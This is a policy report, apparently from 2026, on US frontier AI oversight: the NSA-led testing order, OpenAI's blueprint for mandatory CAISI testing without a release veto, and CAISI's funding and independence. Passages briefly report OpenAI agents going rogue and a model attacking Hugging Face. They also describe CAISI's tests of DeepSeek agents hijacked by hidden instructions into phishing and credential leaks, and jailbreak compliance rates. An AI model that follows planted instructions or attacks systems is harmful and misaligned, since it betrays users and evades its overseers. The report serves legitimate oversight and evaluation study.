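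Trump signed the executive order without a ceremony. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful.

### Section 3 of the signed order

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own computer defences. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

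The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model whose only dangers were biological weapons or loss of control would fall outside the review. Under the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can withhold the results from the company that built the model.

The practical case for using the NSA is that it has expertise in hacking and can work with classified information, which CAISI's experts may not be able to access. The drawback is secrecy. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. It added that foreign developers might hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. Görgen saw the NSA's role as the sharpest contrast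 with drug approval, because the FDA is a civilian regulator whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. OpenAI soon argued for putting CAISI in charge instead.

The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
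- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model goes to the trusted partners, a group much like the companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Much of the coverage got this wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, carried an Associated Press report that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release". The public gets the model after the partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it to themselves. If they kept it for two months, the public could wait three months from the day the government first got access. The order also makes no provision for a developer that has no partners in mind and wants to release straight to the public.

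Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licensing rule, but they could still rely on another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The clause is therefore narrower than Lennett (2026) suggested in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, which described the text as one that "explicitly forbids" an FDA for AI. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable rights under the order, so a developer could not sue the government for violating the clause. When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable 5 ten days later, it used export controls, a separate authority that the clause did not affect.

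The order does not specify what happens if the government finds that a model is dangerous, which is the most important practical question. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* on May 20 that the draft would put this off. The order also contains no new money for the work, which is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

The hypothetical developer could therefore ask the NSA whether its model is covered and, if it is, offer 30 days of access, five days, or none. It could release the model without penalty even if the reviewers were late or found something alarming. Under Hassett's version, an alarming finding would have kept the model off the market until the developer had added safeguards good enough to prove it safe.

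Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain control over AI. Both could be right, because Sanders was describing what the text requires and Thierer was describing what officials might do with it. Ropes & Gray, taking a view similar to Thierer's, said that once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* focuses more on the text and describes the order as the end of a "brief flirtation" with licensing.

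The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would show how the review worked in practice, but outsiders had little chance to compare it with the rules. On September 9, more than five weeks after the framework's deadline, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

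## OpenAI's June 2026 proposal: mandatory testing without a veto

On June 3, the day after Trump signed the order, Sam Altman took a different plan to Capitol Hill. OpenAI wanted Congress to require government testing of the most capable models, which the order had not done, and to let developers make every release decision. Headlines mostly reported the second request, which made Altman seem to want less regulation than OpenAI's policy paper recommended.

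### Altman's visit on June 3

According to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, OpenAI released a statement that day opposing approval and asking for more testing money. It also wanted the Commerce Department to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Rozen noted that federal requirements could hurt AI companies' profits if they slowed releases. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026).

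OpenAI asked for mandatory testing in the blueprint it released on the day of the visit, alongside a short announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that morning that OpenAI would press for mandatory testing. According to a Politico story that simplenewschannel (2026) reposted, he thought it was too early to discuss approval and said "you have to do these first steps" before working out what else to add. The Next Web, however, understood the visit as an effort to keep government testing voluntary.

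Lehane praised the order's general direction but wanted CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the main developers, to play a larger part. He also worried that a classified benchmark would leave companies unsure which models the government wanted to see. Altman was more positive, writing on social media that the order "gets the balance right", according to UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026). He told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile the order with OpenAI's recommendations. Congress could add a testing mandate to a voluntary programme, but it would first have to choose between the National Security Agency and CAISI as the lead tester.

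Besides White House officials, Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Bernie Sanders, and he spoke to Semafor on his way into the office of House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. Johnson called his meeting "very good, productive" and said they discussed a "light touch" framework that would prevent some of AI's harms. Such a framework probably wouldn't require pre-release approval, but Johnson didn't commit to mandatory testing either. Semafor didn't quote Jeffries or Schumer, the two Democrats whose support a bipartisan bill would most need.

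Sanders and Altman talked mainly about who should own AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, reported that Altman asked for the meeting shortly after Sanders proposed a 50 percent public stake in companies such as OpenAI. Altman supported public equity but not a 50 percent stake. Sanders also objected to the AI industry's election spending. His spokesman said afterwards that Altman "did not commit to any of those" points, while Altman called the conversation "great". Cappelletti and Kim recorded no exchange about approving models. Sanders did say the administration's order showed that "even these guys are beginning to catch on" to the risks, although he had also dismissed it as doing almost nothing.

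Other lawmakers doubted that Congress would act at all. When Semafor asked Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether a bill could pass in 2026, she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterm elections, when they might control the House or the Senate and write the bill themselves.

### What the blueprint would require

In its nine-page blueprint, OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first, by making it permanent, funding it, and having its director report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet-level official. CAISI would also get the power to hire quickly at competitive pay, and access to classified computers. Congress would then require the most capable models to go through CAISI's evaluation before public release, but only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity."

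OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide whether CAISI was ready, or set a deadline for that decision. If Congress enacted the proposal as written, an administration that disliked testing could delay the mandate for years by keeping CAISI small. A fixed starting date would prevent that, but testing might then begin before CAISI was ready.

The blueprint sets no compute or revenue threshold for the "most capable" models. OpenAI seems to mean models like the hypothetical company's, which was trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and can give serious help with hacking, but nobody could be sure until Congress or CAISI set a threshold. OpenAI does want clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that small updates can be released without one.

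CAISI's role would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publicly disclose CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the executive order requires that much disclosure.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not specify how many days CAISI would have.

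#### Audits and outside assessments

Large developers would also hire an independent organisation every year to check whether they were following federal safety requirements and their own published safety framework. Unlike CAISI's evaluation of a particular model, this audit would cover how the company is run. The auditors might find, for example, that a developer had skipped a test it had promised to do.

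OpenAI separately proposes periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. These would cover models that developers use internally, the security of their weights, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. They would fill a gap in the main proposal, because testing before public release misses models that a company uses only internally.

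Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the blueprint, doubts that Congress needs to build a private auditing industry. Few qualified auditors exist, and developers can pressure auditors they choose and pay. Governments normally certify outside assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves. With about five frontier developers, Khan argues, government staff could probably start sooner and stay more independent. That would add to CAISI's work, though, and OpenAI already wants it to test models, write standards and coordinate with other countries.

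#### Displacing state laws

In exchange for the federal rules, Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on areas such as child safety, energy and education. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt requirements that California, New York and Illinois have already developed, such as published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

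If preemption started on the day the president signed the bill, developers could spend years free of state rules without yet facing working federal ones. California's S.B. 53 is already in force, while Khan expects the federal testing methods to take years. OpenAI wants preemption only with the federal framework "in place", which a lawmaker could read as either enacted or operating. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal version of it was operating.

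Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, liked most of the blueprint but worried about how much the states would give up. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that Congress could reasonably displace state rules that duplicate federal ones on audits and transparency. He considered displacing every state law on frontier risk a much bigger concession, because Congress might never return to the subject. He also expected lawmakers to weaken the state provisions further as they negotiated, and feared that federal officials would enforce the result selectively or not at all.

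#### Penalties and the government's own use

Companies that broke their transparency, reporting or safety obligations would face "enforceable consequences", but OpenAI suggests no penalty amounts. Mowshowitz thought million-dollar fines would mean little to companies this large, and even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough on their own. The blueprint also opposes any blanket exemption from liability for severe harm. Khan points out that this leaves Congress to settle hard questions such as who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether a developer that had followed the rules would have a defence.

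Federal agencies would have to keep frontier systems off government devices unless the systems had gone through "a recognized safety evaluation". For sensitive work, agencies also couldn't buy products that rely on unevaluated models. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable parts because the government already has the authority to restrict its own purchasing. These restrictions would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate with CAISI even without a fine.

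But the ban depends on whether a model has been evaluated, regardless of the result. Agencies could still refuse to buy a model that did badly, but OpenAI's wording wouldn't require them to.

### The case against approval

OpenAI rejects pre-release approval in one sentence of the blueprint and argues against it only briefly. Its reasons concern delay, gradual releases and the danger of a single gatekeeper. Lehane added the point about timing.

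The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay. Those held up by a slow approval office would include security teams that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) argued that trusted defenders need new models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers.

A deadline would prevent most of this delay, and Congress could add one to an approval law too. If the law treated a model as approved when the office hadn't decided within 60 days, a slow office would hold up a developer no longer than it would under OpenAI's plan. The office could then block only models it had examined in time and found too dangerous, so delay is a weak argument against giving it that power.

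OpenAI also wants to protect "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use each one. If every step required permission, a developer would have a reason to combine its changes into fewer, larger releases, with effects that are harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but compulsory testing creates a similar incentive, because each covered version has to wait for CAISI. For this concern, the threshold for re-evaluation therefore matters more than the veto. Learning from use is also least suitable for the worst dangers. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't undo a successful attack on a hospital's computers or recall published weights.

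The blueprint warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper". Officials can make mistakes, favour one company or punish another. Developers had some reason to fear this in 2026, when the White House stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos although no law governed releases. OpenAI proposes letting outside researchers and testing companies examine a model before or alongside CAISI.

More testers would improve the evidence, but under OpenAI's plan the model's developer, which has the most money to gain from the release, would still decide what to do with it. Lehane told reporters that "we don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally". This fits the blueprint if he meant the decision to undergo testing, but not if he meant the decision to release a model, which the blueprint would leave to each lab once testing was complete.

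Lehane's point about timing is more persuasive, because few of the tests an approval office would need exist yet. But this is only a reason to postpone approval, and OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to "take on new responsibilities" later. His argument is also weaker for hacking, which testers can already check. Congress could give officials a veto over models with dangerous hacking abilities without waiting for agreement on how to measure loss of control.

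Dean Ball, who had criticised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a veto point, called OpenAI's proposal reasonable. Mowshowitz quotes Ball's argument that a civilian agency testing models mostly in the open is the best protection against testing turning into licensing. Ball thought the executive order was more likely to lead to licensing because its process is classified.

Mowshowitz found it hard to object to a mandatory test with a time limit and no automatic veto, and thought it would help the developers too. His main question was what would happen if the results were "flashing red". He expected national security officials and the White House to act in that case, with or without authorisation from Congress, and the major developers to cooperate.

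If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI's plan would leave the government with an informal veto. The decision would have no deadline and no published grounds, and the developer might have no way to appeal it. Companies that fear arbitrary officials might do better under a law that gave the government a narrow power to block releases, because the law could also require a deadline, published grounds and an appeal process.

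### A 60-day deadline in practice

Suppose Congress enacts the blueprint with a 60-day deadline, and the hypothetical company gives CAISI its model on day 0.

On day 45, CAISI reports that the model gives serious help with hacking and recommends stronger filters and a limited first release. This completes the evaluation, so the company could release the model to everyone the same day, but it would have to publish the finding and explain why it was ignoring the advice. OpenAI doesn't specify whether publication must come before the release. If the company could publish a month later, customers and the operators of vulnerable systems would get the warning too late to prepare.

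The company might instead spend two weeks on better filters. CAISI's report would then describe the old safeguards, and the company might need a second evaluation, depending on how Congress defined a new version. A badly written rule could make a developer that followed advice wait longer than a competitor that released its model unchanged on day 45.

Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits if criminals used the model would put some pressure on the company. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of the framework but calls it the weakest point for catastrophes, since damages paid after a biological attack don't undo it.

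If CAISI has no findings to publish by day 60 because its staff are busy with other models, the company can release its model without penalty. The company would still have to publish its own transparency report, but the public would have to rely on that account without a government check. If CAISI finished testing on day 75 and found that the model was dangerous, it could say so but could not reverse the release. The government's own ban would presumably still apply until CAISI finished, unless another recognised evaluator had tested the model.

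| Regime | Adverse finding on day 45 | No finding by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer may release, and must publish the finding and its response | Developer may release without penalty |
| June executive order | Developer may release | Developer may release; government access lasts at most 30 days |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer may release if it has cooperated | No deadline; depends on what "participate" means |
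| Pre-release approval without a deadline | No release until officials say yes | No release until officials say yes |

Khan's criticism centres on what happens if CAISI misses the deadline. She writes that "mandatory" comes closer to "advisory", because CAISI can't stop a release even if it finishes testing on time, and it loses its chance to advise if it finishes late. The requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and equipment to meet the deadline.

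Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months, or two a month. At that rate, if every model needed a full 60-day evaluation, CAISI would have to work on about four at once. With staff for only two, it could finish about one a month, and half of the new models would legally reach the public without a government evaluation.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. With one 30-day extension, the hypothetical company would wait until day 90 at the latest. This would help if CAISI was a few weeks behind on a difficult model, but an office with half the staff it needs would soon miss the longer deadline too. Repeated extensions would in effect make release depend on CAISI's approval. Khan also suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must do, which would address the staff shortage that causes the delays.

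Congress would also have to decide when the 60 days begin. OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to cover a delay that the developer caused, for example by giving testers a restricted version of the model until day 50. A law could prevent such delays from using up the 60 days by starting the count only when CAISI had full access, and stopping it whenever the developer failed to answer a question. Officials could abuse that rule by asking endless questions, so it would need a limit.

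Even a well-staffed CAISI would depend on developers for much of its knowledge. OpenAI wants the agency to develop measures of self-improvement with them and to use measurements they supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say. This dependence matters more when testers have to interpret a company's internal data about its research than when they can try an attack themselves.

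### From licensing to testing, 2023–2026

Altman once supported a stronger system than anything in the blueprint. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, he testified that the government would need to limit the dangers of more capable AI, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*. In response to senators' questions, he proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of ability and could revoke those licences. Such an agency could have kept the hypothetical company's model off the market.

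Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. Blumenthal thought companies should have to test their systems and disclose known risks before release, which is close to what OpenAI proposed three years later. Hawley was sceptical of a new agency because, he said, agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", according to techyes' *Congress ai hearing sam altman openai*, a copy of The Verge's coverage. He asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies.

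Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He warned against rules that would slow American companies in their race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). He asked for "one federal framework that is light touch" and said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (The Boston Globe, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). Johnson later used the phrase "light touch" about his own 2026 meeting with Altman.

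The June 2026 blueprint moved OpenAI partway back towards its 2023 position. It kept the single federal framework from 2025 and added mandatory testing, but it did not bring back the licence from 2023. The difference may reflect experience, since CAISI was already testing models without a licensing law by 2026, or the fact that OpenAI had much more to lose from a delayed release than in 2023. Both explanations fit the public record, though OpenAI has an interest in people believing the first.

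In July, OpenAI complained mainly about uncertainty, because the government was testing models before it had finished the framework that the executive order called for. Lehane wanted a "consistent and repeatable approach". He objected to both "an undefined federal process" and a patchwork of state laws, and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He praised the Obernolte–Trahan proposal as a productive step.

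Altman went further on July 29, after two of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. On another visit to Capitol Hill, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In his 2025 testimony, he had warned against slowing down. A law to slow development need not require pre-release approval, however. Congress could, for example, limit how fast companies train larger models and still let them release whatever they had trained.

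By early September, the administration was reviewing Astra, OpenAI's next model and the first the company had rated "critical" for hacking ability. Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A week later, OpenAI was asking Congress to go beyond voluntary measures.

### Whether the September "gates" could stop a release

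On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. The next day, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests. If OpenAI had wanted the law to require models to pass such gates before release, it would have dropped its opposition to a veto.

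Lehane had written something narrower. He mentioned a gate only once, when describing the safeguards OpenAI had adopted for Astra. They included "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment", meaning a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend before more of the company's staff can use it. This gate is a company rule, and Lehane didn't ask Congress to impose it on anyone.

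Such a gate might still stop a release in practice, because OpenAI would be unlikely to sell the public a model it wouldn't trust its own employees with. Lehane also promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough. But OpenAI would run the test and judge the result, and it could change the rule. Senator Bernie Sanders raised this weakness in a letter to Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Meta. He reminded them that OpenAI had said in 2025 it would "halt further development" at a critical level of ability until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders believed AI had reached that level and asked all three companies to pause.

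For federal law, Lehane referred readers back to the June blueprint, under which CAISI may not block a release. He also wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Such a bar would need someone to decide that a developer had failed to meet it and someone to make the developer stop, but Lehane did not say who would do either. If Congress gave both jobs to a federal agency, that agency would have the power to block a model, possibly before it was finished.

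OpenAI was also becoming more flexible about the bills it would accept. Lehane promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". On September 15, he endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. This was perhaps the first time OpenAI had supported mandatory outside assessment in a federal bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called it the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, but OpenAI had already asked for yearly audits in the June blueprint.

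Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI that week as the most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Senate negotiators were then seeking a federal power to block unsafe models. Supporting the talks didn't commit OpenAI to backing that power, and Lehane's essay neither asked for it nor ruled it out.

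## The Commerce Department's testing centre and what more money would buy

OpenAI's plan would let a developer release any model that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) failed to test in time, so the plan depends on how much testing CAISI can do. When Altman visited Washington in June 2026, CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year, a director who had been in the job for less than two months, and no power to make a company cooperate.

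### An office that no law created

The Biden administration set up the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which develops tests and standards and mostly leaves regulation to other agencies. The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety", and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

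In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Supporting secure deployment comes closest to checking whether an American model is safe to release. Because CAISI also promotes American AI abroad, it has a reason to keep quiet about that AI's faults.

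Congress has funded the centre but has never passed a law establishing it, so a Commerce Secretary is largely free to rename, reorganise or close it. Its leadership has also been unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story in ABC News, reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

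Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House Science Committee, 2026), would amend a 2020 law that coordinates federal AI research. Senator Todd Young of Indiana has a bill with the same aim. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director under Young's bill. Such a law would make the centre harder to close, but the Secretary could still choose a weak director.

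### What companies let CAISI see

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

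Removing a model's safeguards lets testers measure what it can do. If an ordinary chatbot refuses to help attack a power station, testers learn something about its filter but little about its abilities. After testing without the filter, they can switch it back on and see how much work it takes to get around it.

All of this is voluntary, as a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal reported when the programme grew in May. A company can refuse to join, or hand over a model late or with its safeguards still on, and CAISI can't fine it or delay the release. CAISI also can't demand the weights, the training data or access to models that a company uses only internally. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights and training data.

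Meta, one of the largest American developers, was not among the five companies with agreements in May. If the hypothetical company from the first section had no agreement either, CAISI might first see its model on release day, through the same service customers use.

### Two evaluations

In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. The American testers measured the model's hacking ability with forty publicly available cybersecurity challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a deliberate flaw to recover a hidden piece of text. The model solved 45 percent of them, including three cryptography challenges that no other tested model solved. The best of the other models solved 35 percent.

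The testers didn't specify what score would have been too high, and they published their findings about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so the first customers couldn't read them before using the model. The test is now out of date. An official would learn little from forty public puzzles about a model like Mythos Preview, which finds unknown flaws in real software. Testing that ability takes realistic targets with no published solutions, and specialists who can confirm that an attack works.

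CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was broader. Published in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away users' login details. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

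CAISI didn't need an agreement to test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download their weights. The findings were also easy to publish, because they made a Chinese company look bad and its American competitors look good. The centre would find it harder to publish equally bad results about an American model a week before its launch.

### What Congress has paid for

On January 23, Trump signed the law that funds the Commerce Department for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for work through CAISI. A letter to House appropriators that April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), asked them to fund NIST's AI work fully and put the institute's total at $1.85 billion. CAISI's $10 million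 maximum is about half of one percent of that total.

CAISI had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, frontier models went from failing most of the forty puzzles to finding serious flaws in every major operating system.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the White House's 2027 budget request included $28 million for CAISI, up from a current $11 million. The money would pay for tests of hacking and of chemical and biological threats, and for studies of Chinese models. It would also support the "global adoption of American AI". But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million.

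House appropriators were less generous. In its report on the 2027 bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) allowed up to $15 million for CAISI, but told NIST to spend part of it on grants for AI chip security. The committee didn't say how much, so testing might get most of the extra $5 million or almost none of it.

Neither figure had become law by early December. On September 1, Congress passed a stopgap to keep the government running until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12, and the Associated Press still reported the centre's funding as $10 million a year that month. Six months after Altman asked Congress for more testing money, it had not approved a full-year increase.

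The $100 million figure comes from Obernolte. H.R. 9363 would authorise only $20 million a year, less than the White House requested. When the Science Committee considered the bill, Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

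Neil Chilson's count implied two model releases a month, or 24 a year, which allows a rough estimate of what these sums would buy.

| Budget | Amount a year | Amount per model, if CAISI did nothing but test |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | Up to $10 million | $0.4 million |
| House committee, 2027 | Up to $15 million | $0.6 million |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | $0.8 million |
| White House request, 2027 | $28 million | $1.2 million |
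| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | $3.3 million |
| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million | $4.2 million |

The British figure is based on the Associated Press's comparison, which put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Britain spends several times as much on testing and research as the United States, where most of the leading Western models come from, even though Britain has far fewer frontier developers.

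The amounts per model are overstated, because CAISI also writes standards and studies foreign models. Obernolte and Trahan's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have it license private auditors. If a tester costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. With $100 million, CAISI could employ 200 testers at the same cost and have half the money left for computers, secure rooms and outside contractors.

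### Pay, secure computers and specialists

CAISI would need the right staff and computers as well as a larger appropriation, so OpenAI also asked for faster hiring at competitive pay, access to classified computers, and scientists with expertise in hacking, biological weapons and national security.

The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that this made experts hard to recruit. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays would bring in current knowledge, but they create a conflict of interest, because a tester on a two-year posting may be judging a past or future employer. Special hiring rules should therefore come with limits on working on a former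 employer's models, though with about five frontier developers in the field, such limits would exclude many of the best candidates. Higher pay would make longer careers in government more attractive.

Classified computers matter most for testing whether a model gives useful help with nuclear or biological weapons. The tester has to compare the model's answers with what the government knows about how such weapons work, and much of that is secret. Even the questions can reveal secrets, so the tester can't send them to a company's ordinary servers. The model has to run on a machine that the government has approved for classified information, so the developer has to trust the government with its weights or install a copy on a secure system. Without such machines, CAISI would have to leave the most sensitive tests to the National Security Agency or the national laboratories.

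Testing requires biologists because a model's wrong answers can look convincing. A tester without laboratory experience could rate detailed instructions for growing a virus as dangerous even though they would fail at the third step. The same tester could miss a short, unremarkable correction that solves the problem on which most beginners get stuck. Testers usually settle such doubts with a trial in which some volunteers use the model, others use only the internet, and specialists compare their work. This takes weeks and requires a safe substitute for the real pathogen and people qualified to design the trial.

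Hacking is easier to score, but finding out what a model can do takes skill. A model working alone may fail at an attack that it could complete with better tools, more attempts or a hint about where to look. If the testers don't try those, they will understate the danger. An understaffed CAISI might have two weeks to test a model before its release, while criminals will have months to experiment with it afterwards. Much of the value of a bigger budget would come from letting testers run more attempts and spend longer on each one.

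### The move towards the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official.

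The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported on November 8 that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

In its reply, reported by ABC News, the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". None of this addresses whether a political office could change a test result. Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible given how little money it got inside NIST. A White House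 official had also told The Information about coordination problems. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CAISSI are all involved in testing, so somebody has to coordinate them. But a White House office could set the timetable without having any say over the findings.

The evidence for the closer ties is fairly good, since the two accounts broadly agree despite coming from different kinds of sources. Neither gives an example of the White House altering a finding. The more tangible problem is that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, two months before the reported transfers, members of Congress began asking why, so the new arrangement can't be the whole explanation. The White House also withheld the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

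CAISI was never legally independent of the president, because it sat in a department whose head the president can dismiss, but it did have some distance. NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement, and a scientist there could report an unwelcome result without first clearing it with the people who negotiate with AI companies. The cabinet-level reporting line in OpenAI's blueprint would also reduce that distance. It would give CAISI more influence in Washington but would not protect it from political pressure.

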